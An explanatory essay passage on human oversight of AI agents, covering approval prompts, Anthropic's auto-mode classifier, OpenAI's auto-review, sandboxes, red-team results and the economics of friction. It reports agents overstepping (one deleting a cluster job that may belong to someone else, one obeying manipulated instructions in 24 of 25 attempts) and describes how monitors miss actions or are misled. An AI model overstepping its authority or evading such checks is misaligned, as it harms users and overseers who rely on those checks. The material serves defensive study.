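| Training and exercises | Staff regularly do the task without AI, or practise judging its output | Apparently none |
| Workload and scheduling | Staff take breaks, rotate between tasks or share long shifts | Apparently none |
| Role design | Reviewers know the subject and don't benefit from approving the work | Apparently none |

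Breaks, rotation and separate roles, like planted errors, don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired. But an employer has to organise them, so they are little help to someone using an agent at home.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed two of the monitoring measures themselves. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other tracks whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which might mean the agent has learned to win approval from people who aren't reading closely. Both measures are plausible, but what they detect can have harmless causes. For example, a reviewer may ask fewer questions because the agent has started to explain itself better. Employers would need planted errors or later audits to tell the difference.

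Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects on people's thinking are modest and will fade as they adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people judge search results before acting on them, while an agent takes many of the actions itself. They also argue that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of the evidence for lasting harm is also weak, such as a blog post and a Reddit thread in which users complain about supervising AI.

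The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong or increase unwarranted trust, and that no interface can fix an exhausting work schedule. The Ledger experiment gives the objection some support, since most of the fall in harmful approvals came from giving people more information. But even with the best prompt, people still approved about a quarter of harmful requests.

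The third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that they won't need human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training agents on tired users' approvals could make matters worse. Better alignment would still reduce the number of failures people have to catch. But users would then have even less practice at catching any that remained, which is Bainbridge's irony.

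## When should the system decide instead of the user?

The main alternative to keeping users attentive is to limit what an agent can do and have software review most of what remains. The case for this is strong where a fixed limit can prevent the harm outright, or where users would approve almost everything without reading it. But a very careful human reviewer may still do better than the software, and nobody seems to have published data on whether people hand over riskier work once the software decides for them.

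### The hierarchy of controls

Workplace safety specialists have long ranked protective measures by how much they demand of workers. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US public health agency, lists five levels, from most to least preferred. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for AI agents.

| Level | Workplace example | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Don't connect the payment account |
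| Substitution | Use plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Give the agent a disposable copy of the database |
| Engineering controls | Install barriers or ventilation | Sandboxes and automated checks |
| Administrative controls | Train staff and rotate jobs | Approval prompts, training and breaks |
| Personal protective equipment | Wear gloves | Backups that users have to remember to make |

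The top three levels rank higher because they work without much human effort. An approval prompt protects only people who read it every time, just as gloves protect only people who wear them correctly every time. According to the CDC, the best engineering controls also stop users from modifying them and don't interfere with the work. Approval prompts meet neither criterion well, since many Claude Code users have switched them off or written rules to avoid them.

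The ranking is a rule of thumb, and it leaves out what people give up. Removing an agent's access to email prevents it from sending useful messages as well as wrong ones. Substitution can also create new risks. Giving an agent a copy of a customer database protects the original from deletion, but the data could also leak from the copy.

### How auto mode reviews an action

As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action in Claude Code's auto mode goes through these steps:

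1. Reading and searching files goes ahead, as does anything covered by a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode sets aside broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A separate AI model, called a classifier, looks at everything else. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt.
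4. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same action again and reasons through it before deciding.
5. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to continue.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running without a screen on which to ask, it stops.

The default rules cover more than 20 kinds of action, including destroying data, weakening security and changing shared systems. A few bans, such as the one on sending passwords to an outside address, apply even if the user asks, and organisations can add their own.

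For most other actions, the check has to work out what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. It also removes what the agent has read, which makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate the check. However, the check then can't distinguish a job name the agent found in a search from one it made up.

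The second look in step 4 reduces false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of safe actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping, 17% for the full check, was only 6.6% for the quick stage. (With so few cases, the true rate for the full check could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.)

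Long unattended runs would be difficult without the second stage. The false alarm rate would be 8.5%, so an agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions. With the second stage, the rate is 0.4% and reaching 20 blocks would take about 5,000 actions. Anthropic has therefore accepted that the system will miss more harmful actions in order to interrupt less often.

### Does auto mode reduce harm in real use?

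In its August announcement, Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

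Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action himself when working on live systems. If many users do this, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of review were equally good.

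The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would be at least 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode could look slightly worse. Auto mode sessions may also contain more actions, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode more. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference.

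Outside testing gives better evidence about the check itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting simulated harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the cases that got past the check and kept others secret. Anthropic then improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

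The improved check caught about half of the secret cases that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic could not have tailored its changes to the secret cases, so the improvement probably extends to other cases of the same kind. But Apollo designed the cases to expose weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

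Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes some of the harder design problems. One is whether a check should intervene when an agent writes a risky script or only when the agent runs it. Intervening early blocks more harmless work, but waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent damage. It is also unclear what counts as informed consent when a task runs for days.

A third company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether attackers could manipulate the agent through material it reads. None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded even with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result. Anthropic commissioned the test, and Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that the problem is solved.

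### How OpenAI's reviewer compares

Codex's automated reviewer considers only requests to act outside the sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Switching from manual to automated approval changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox's limits the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so users had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

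The reviewer refused 90.3% of simulated cases in which an agent went too far, while auto mode caught 83% of real cases. We can't tell from these rates which is better because the cases were different. In Trajectory Labs' test, the success rate of attacks against an OpenAI model fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review, though the model remained easier to manipulate than Claude. OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

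OpenAI's approach relies less on a model's judgment, because the sandbox contains most actions whatever the agent intends. But the reviewer does not check what the agent does inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands.

### Limits that need no judgment

Some safeguards don't require a person or a model to judge each action. The most familiar is the sandbox, which has to restrict both file and network access, according to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). If an agent can read private files and connect to any website, it can leak those files. If it can change any file, it may be able to remove the limits on its network access. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

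Permissions can also be narrow within the sandbox. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, users can let the agent read a folder without changing it, or change files without deleting any. Passwords stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs. Anthropic chose stricter limits for Cowork partly because it can't expect office workers to judge programmers' commands.

These limits also help when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions that looked routine. The agent carried them out in 24 of 25 attempts. A check based on the user's wishes gives little basis for blocking such instructions, but a limit on which files the agent can read or where it can send data applies regardless of who gave them.

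Fixed limits have gaps too. Cowork once let files leave through an approved address because the software checked the destination but not whose account would receive them. Isolating the agent also kept companies' security software from monitoring its activity.

Many of the rules people want to set are too subtle for fixed permissions to enforce. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in Claude Code's instruction files. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of them, and human labels suggested a lower figure. A permission can block a particular command or folder, but it can't detect a secret inside an ordinary file. Summer Yue's rule was easier to enforce, because read-only access to her inbox would have let the agent suggest deletions without making any.

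Other measures leave time to catch a mistake or a way to undo it. Delayed sending needs no decision from the user when the agent acts, but somebody still has to notice a mistake before the delay ends, so messages written overnight should wait until morning. Software can also save a copy before every destructive change, as *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes. Users then don't have to remember to make a backup, although restoring a copy has the same limits as any other form of undo.

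### Will users offset a safeguard they don't notice?

A safeguard can't lead people to take more risk if they don't know about it, so a silent backup should cause less offsetting than a prominent undo button. But hiding the backup would conflict with telling users plainly what the system does. Users who don't know about it may waste time rebuilding a lost file, and they can't tell which of their other files aren't backed up.

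Developers can be open about a safeguard without advertising it. When users connect an account or turn on automatic approval, developers could explain what the safeguard covers and what it misses. They could leave out messages such as "12 threats blocked this week". A notice that the agent has just tried to delete a live database is still useful because it gives the user a reason to check the current task. No study appears to have tested whether this approach reduces offsetting.

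Auto mode is hard to overlook anyway. At Gusto, it blocked something in about 10% of sessions. Martin Emde, who works on the company's AI tools, told Vorwerck that seeing auto mode block at the right time "gives us the confidence to move quickly". That confidence may be justified, but it may also make users less careful, as confidence in antilock brakes can do to drivers.

Even users who never think about the check have a reason to delegate more, because delegating now involves fewer interruptions. One complaint about manual approval in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, was that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's engineers also say that tight limits on an agent let people relax their oversight. This is sensible if the limits also cover the new work, but it means some of the extra delegation is intentional.

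### What happened to delegation?

Anthropic has extended the default since August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. A configuration for health data still started with manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* continues to suggest manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

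Anthropic does not appear to have published data on how delegation changed after the switch. The closest figure came out a week before the switch, when Vorwerck reported that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This doesn't show that people delegated more, because approval prompts were themselves interruptions, and removing them would lengthen the gaps even if users assigned the same tasks.

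Individual accounts suggest new kinds of delegation. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, often runs three or four sessions at once. One agent he started at 10 pm worked until 5 am and produced three code submissions. But Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and more hours of work don't necessarily mean more risk. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve measurable test results, which makes many of their mistakes easy to spot.

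Agents were also becoming more independent before auto mode existed. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which summarizes a study of the company's staff, reports that the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2 between February and August 2025. Simply comparing data from before and after the new default would wrongly attribute some of this trend to auto mode.

Outside researchers might produce better data. Anthropic gave three research groups a way to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, before the default changed. A similar study of later conversations could compare how many irreversible actions people delegated before and after the change, but it would have to separate the effect of the default from the effect of better models.

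### When people should still decide

Making automatic review the default can protect users who catch few harmful actions themselves but harm users who catch most of them. Suppose the automatic review catches 83% of harmful actions. A user who caught 14% by hand would go from 86 misses per 100 harmful actions to 17. If they then delegated twice as much equally risky work, they would have 34 misses, still far fewer than before. A user who caught 90% by hand would go from 10 misses to 17, or to 34 if they delegated twice as much.

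This is why Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Most users are unlikely to review every action that carefully, but they may manage it for a handful a week.

People can also have information that the check lacks. For example, a database labelled "test" may be the one the finance team uses every Friday. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode may allow a risky action when it lacks such context. Unfamiliar situations are therefore a good reason to ask the user, provided the user has more information than the software about what is at stake.

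Relying on automatic review could make users worse at stepping in. Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, which may be when a task has become confusing or the agent keeps attempting something harmful. By then the user may have been away for hours. Bainbridge describes a similar problem for operators who have to take over a failing plant without knowing its current state. The first approval prompt should at least list what the automatic review blocked, why, and what the agent has already changed.

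Some decisions also need a person to take responsibility for them. Kunsman told Vorwerck, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

But a person can be responsible for a decision without having contributed much to it. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists analysed data with an agent and recommended a policy. At four points, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

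Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But a company that requires a specialist's approval presumably wants an independent judgment, and these specialists' approval would have added little to the agent's view.

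## Can careful designs survive competition?

Users feel friction every time they use an agent, but they rarely see it help. If one approval prompt in 2,000 is for a harmful action, and users refuse 13.6% of those, as in Anthropic's experiment, one prompt in about 14,700 prevents harm. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would benefit about once every 147 working days. If only one firm adds friction, it may therefore lose customers to firms that don't. European payment checks suggest that friction can last if a rule requires it of every firm and exempts low-risk actions. Most agents aren't yet subject to such a rule, although some ask for approval anyway before they spend money or send email.

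### Why both firms remove their prompts

Suppose two firms sell similar agents. Each has a million users and makes $100 a year per user. If only one firm removes its approval prompts, 200,000 of its rival's users switch to it. But removing the prompts costs a firm $15 per user in refunds, support and lost goodwill. The table shows each firm's annual profit.

| | B keeps its prompts | B removes its prompts |
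|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its prompts** | A $100m, B $100m | A $80m, B $102m |
| **A removes its prompts** | A $102m, B $80m | A $85m, B $85m |

A earns more by removing its prompts whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both remove their prompts and earn $85 million, although they would have earned $100 million if both had kept them.

Fairly small changes would alter the outcome. If removing the prompts cost a firm $21 per user instead of $15, each firm would do better to keep them whatever the other did. At $18, neither would want to remove them first, but each would do so if the other did. Both firms would also keep the prompts if fewer than 150,000 users were willing to switch, so a developer can protect useful prompts by making them less annoying.

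The first firm to remove its prompts gains $2 million a year while its rival keeps its own, but loses $15 million a year once the rival follows. The rival can copy the change in a software update, so a patient firm might keep its prompts. Restraint is harder to sustain as more firms enter the market, and an explicit agreement between rivals to keep their prompts might breach competition law.

### Two kinds of friction that people rejected

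For the 1974 model year, the US government required most new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people in the front seats had buckled up. The interlock increased belt use, at least at first. Leon Robertson, who later criticised Peltzman's statistics, found that drivers wore belts about twice as often in these cars as in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light.

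But drivers hated the interlock. Its sensor could mistake a dog or a bag of groceries on the passenger seat for an unbelted person, and many owners disabled the system. In October 1974, Congress barred the regulator from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds.

The interlock rule applied to every carmaker, so competition wasn't what ended it. A mandate solves the two-firm problem, but voters can still get rid of one they find unbearable. The interlock was especially vulnerable because it stopped everyone, including someone moving a car a few metres up a driveway.

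Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in January 2007, asked users for permission whenever a program tried to make changes affecting the whole computer. Many older programs requested this level of access without needing it, so the prompts were frequent. Apple mocked them in a television advert.

The annoyance was partly deliberate. David Cross, a Microsoft manager, said in 2008 that the prompts were meant to annoy users and so put pressure on software makers to fix their programs. This seems to have worked to some extent. Microsoft reported that the number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell from about 775,000 to 168,000 in a year, and that the share of sessions with a prompt fell from a half to a third.

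Windows 7, released in 2009, went further and by default stopped asking when users changed most Windows settings themselves. Before its release, the blogger Long Zheng showed that a malicious program could imitate the user and turn the prompts off without anyone noticing. Microsoft then required a prompt for that change. The company was right that most of the prompts were unnecessary, but it had nearly removed the one that kept malicious programs from secretly turning off the rest.

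Microsoft had little competition in desktop software at the time, so Vista doesn't fit the two-firm problem well either. In both cases, people objected mainly to being stopped when nothing was wrong.

### Why European payment checks lasted

Since September 2019, EU law has required "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). Regulators extended the deadline for online card payments to the end of 2020 or later.

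The rules bind all payment providers, so a bank can't win customers by dropping the check altogether. But they also exempt many payments. A provider can skip the check for online payments of up to €30, until several small payments in a row trigger it again. For larger card payments that look low-risk, the limit depends on the provider's own fraud rate:

| Provider's fraud rate is no more than | It can skip the check for payments up to |
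|---|---|
| 0.13% | €100 |
| 0.06% | €250 |
| 0.01% | €500 |

A provider that wants to interrupt its customers less therefore has to reduce fraud first. The law also makes skipping the check risky. If the customer's bank doesn't require strong authentication, the customer bears no loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

In a 2024 report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found lower fraud rates for payments with strong authentication than for those without it, especially for card payments. This comparison may understate the effect of authentication, because providers are supposed to skip it only when the risk is low. Fraud rates on card payments were also about ten times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not apply. Payments abroad differ in other ways, so authentication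 probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The evidence on abandoned purchases is weaker. A 2023 study for the European Commission estimated that failed transactions linked to the new checks had cost merchants tens of billions of euros. This figure probably overstates lost sales, since some customers would have tried again or paid another way, and some failed payments would have been fraudulent. Still, the cost was large, and a merchant acting alone would have had good reason to avoid it.

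The comparison with agents has an important limit, because strong authentication establishes who is approving a payment but not whether they should approve it. It does little for a customer whom a criminal has persuaded to pay, and a fingerprint scan won't reveal that an agent has put the wrong item in the basket.

### What agents ask users to confirm

In September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. In December, it extended access from subscribers paying at least $100 a month to those paying $20. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct as rivals to Dots.

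Dots AI agents still need the user's approval to buy anything through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase. Users review the merchant, items, total and card, then approve with a fingerprint or face scan. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI kept the approval requirement when it opened Wallet to US subscribers on the $20 plan. But the requirement may not last, because the goal is for agents eventually to have more control, as Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*.

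The usual default for apps connected to ChatGPT, such as email, is to approve low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists actions that may need more review, including sending an email, deleting a file, changing who has access to something and making a purchase. ChatGPT may ask the user about these or refuse to do them.

Some of ChatGPT's prompts also include a button that approves the current action and all future low-risk actions on the same account. A user who is tired of prompts can remove many of them with one click, when they are least likely to think about it. OpenAI limits this risk by not offering the broader "Always allow" button for actions that need additional safety review.

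Meta launched Muse three weeks before Dots. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that a separate agent called Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and asks the user when necessary. Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's executives told reporters that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them.

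Coding agents are asking users for fewer approvals. OpenAI still recommends that Codex users start in a mode where the agent asks before using the internet or leaving the project folder. In the desktop app, users must enable less restrictive modes in the settings before they can select them, according to OpenAI's guide to permissions. Anthropic has gone further by making automatic review the default. In October, it announced that it would extend this default from Claude Code to most Claude apps on its individual and team plans.

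Firms are also changing who gets these agents by default. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) state that when Dots launched, access for large organisations was off unless an administrator turned it on. Seven weeks later, from 18 November, it was on unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. The change means more people will have an agent without anyone having decided that they should, although it doesn't remove any approval prompts.

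Competition hasn't yet removed the prompts for purchases and email from the main personal agents. But these products have been competing for only three months, and payment companies and retailers may be helping to keep the prompts in place. OpenAI built Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and some retailers ban agents altogether.

### How firms advertise fewer interruptions

Developers promote agents' independence more than checking. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". Anthropic advertises the ninefold increase in how long Claude works between interruptions. One of its customers, Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, told Vorwerck that employees no longer have to monitor their agents "for hours on end".

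Journalists can add to the pressure. When OpenAI launched its earlier agent Operator, Futurism complained that having to confirm important actions "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user.

The strongest sales argument for auto mode is probably Anthropic's report that its users at business customers ship about 25% more code changes. Switching to auto mode probably raises output by less than that. A full 25% would give a company with 40 programmers the equivalent of ten more. The most productive programmers may have chosen auto mode first, which would inflate the figure. Anthropic counts submissions, so splitting the same work into smaller pieces would also raise it. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the extra changes later needed fixing.

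But the figure doesn't have to be accurate to influence buyers. Even a tenth of the reported gain would be worth one extra programmer to that company. A rival that kept manual approval would have to convince the company that its prompts prevented losses of similar value, and almost nobody has the data to do that.

### What competition gets right

Some friction should disappear. If prompts take up time worth more than the harm they prevent, users are better off without them, even if both firms in the earlier example would have earned more by keeping them.

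Unpopular friction may also protect people less than it appears to. People rate cognitive forcing poorly even when it helps them, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already start with permission checks bypassed. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompts were making its engineers more likely to bypass checks entirely. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro had begun building his own substitute, which used a small AI model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Without automatic review, users like these might have had no review at all.

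Firms also compete on safety. SiliconANGLE reports that Meta is trying to set Muse apart mainly through its privacy and security features. Anthropic published test results comparing auto mode's resistance to attacks with Codex's. It also stopped charging most subscribers for the computing that its automated check uses, which removes a reason to turn the check off. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", so OpenAI evidently thinks control helps sell an agent.

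This competition works best for qualities that buyers can observe. A user can count interruptions on the first day but can't easily tell whether an automated check catches 60% or 90% of harmful actions. If one action in 2,000 is harmful and the agent takes 100 actions a day, the worse check would miss a harmful action about every 50 working days and the better check about every 200. Users would need months to notice the difference, and they might not notice some of the misses.

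Buyers therefore reliably favor products with fewer prompts, but they favor products with better checks only if somebody measures how well the checks work. Firms may also loosen a safeguard after it has helped sell the product, as Tesla did with some of its driver reminders.

### Laws on oversight and consumer protection

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires firms to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. Firms must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias.

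The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027 for AI used in fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, it will not cover many agents. An agent that manages somebody's own inbox is probably not high-risk, though one that an employer uses to rank job applicants may be.

Article 14 might also encourage the wrong kind of friction. A firm could try to comply by adding an approval button and a warning about automation bias. The warning would probably help less than training in which users see the system fail. Regulators would learn more by asking firms what share of errors their users catch, measured, for example, with planted test cases.

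Consumer protection law applies more widely but is better suited to false claims than to missing friction. If Meta promised a complete audit trail and Muse left out some actions, regulators could call the promise deceptive. But a firm that removes a prompt hasn't necessarily misled anyone. US regulators can also act against unfair practices, but they have to show that the practice causes substantial harm, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A firm would argue that fewer interruptions are a benefit and that users could have turned the prompts back on.

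### Making firms or insurers pay

Liability could change firms' incentives more directly because it raises the cost of removing a useful safeguard. In the two-firm example, an extra liability cost of $6 per user is enough to make both firms keep their prompts.

New EU product liability rules, which apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. A developer may have to pay if a defect destroys a person's private data. But the rules don't cover data used only for work, or purely financial losses such as a payment to the wrong person, so they would give firms little reason to prevent those losses.

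Liability rules can backfire if user approval frees a firm from paying for losses, because the firm then has a reason to add prompts for everything, whether or not anyone reads them. The European payment rules instead put more of the risk on a bank that skips the check. A similar rule for agents could hold the developer responsible unless its prompt had shown the user the consequence that caused the loss.

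Insurers could reward careful designs without a new law. Suppose a company pays $50,000 a year to insure against its agents' mistakes, and a safeguard cuts expected claims by a fifth. A matching discount of $10,000 would pay for 20,000 prompts a year if each takes 50 cents' worth of a user's time. But insurers need records of past losses to set such discounts, and few exist yet because agents are so new.

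Insurance can also cause offsetting. Muse users who pay through Link, a payment service run by Stripe, get free cover for lost or damaged items and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. This makes some mistakes cheaper to fix, but it might make people less careful about what they approve. No study appears to have tested whether it does.

### Business customers

Large companies are well placed to demand careful designs, since they bear much of the cost when an agent damages their systems and have staff who can compare safeguards. Nuro did not let its engineers skip permission checks because of legal and security concerns, and its engineers block the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto runs a separate layer of checks on its agents' requests to connected tools.

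Developers already give these customers more control. Administrators can set Claude Code's default mode for the whole company or turn auto mode off. OpenAI says that companies using Presence, its product for customer service and similar work, decide what the agent can do and when it needs approval.

But business customers also gain from faster work, so they won't always choose more friction. Their rules may do nothing to protect people who use agents at home, who have less expertise and nobody to set safe defaults for them. Developers could help by offering everyone the limits that large customers have tested, such as a simple switch that stops an agent from messaging other people without approval.

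### Ratings and common standards

Independent ratings could help buyers judge an agent's safeguards. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records what OpenAI has disclosed about that product, including tests of its biological and cyber capabilities and the outside testers involved. Buyers would also need to know how many harmful actions each agent's safeguards stop, how many safe ones they block, and how much of the user's time they take.

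A rating that covered only the first of these would reward an agent that asked about everything. The testers should also measure the agent with people using it, since even an excellent prompt doesn't help users who turn it off. In the two-firm example, even a modest rating could matter if it kept 50,001 of the 200,000 users from switching.

Common standards could reduce the advantage of dropping a safeguard if firms have to follow them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes practices that developers share in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), but this doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They conclude that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives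 and accountability. They also say that doubts about agents' reliability are holding back adoption, which suggests that firms could all gain from a standard that buyers trust.

Payments may be the easiest place to start, because a retailer or bank can enforce a rule that the agent's developer would rather relax. A proposal published by Fortune (2026) would attach the user's rule to the purchase in a digitally signed record. The retailer would check the record at checkout and stop a purchase that broke the rule, even if the agent had broader access to the account. The user's limit would then remain even if the developer removed its own prompts. Retailers would have to adopt the system first, and it would not stop an agent from deleting files or sending an embarrassing email.
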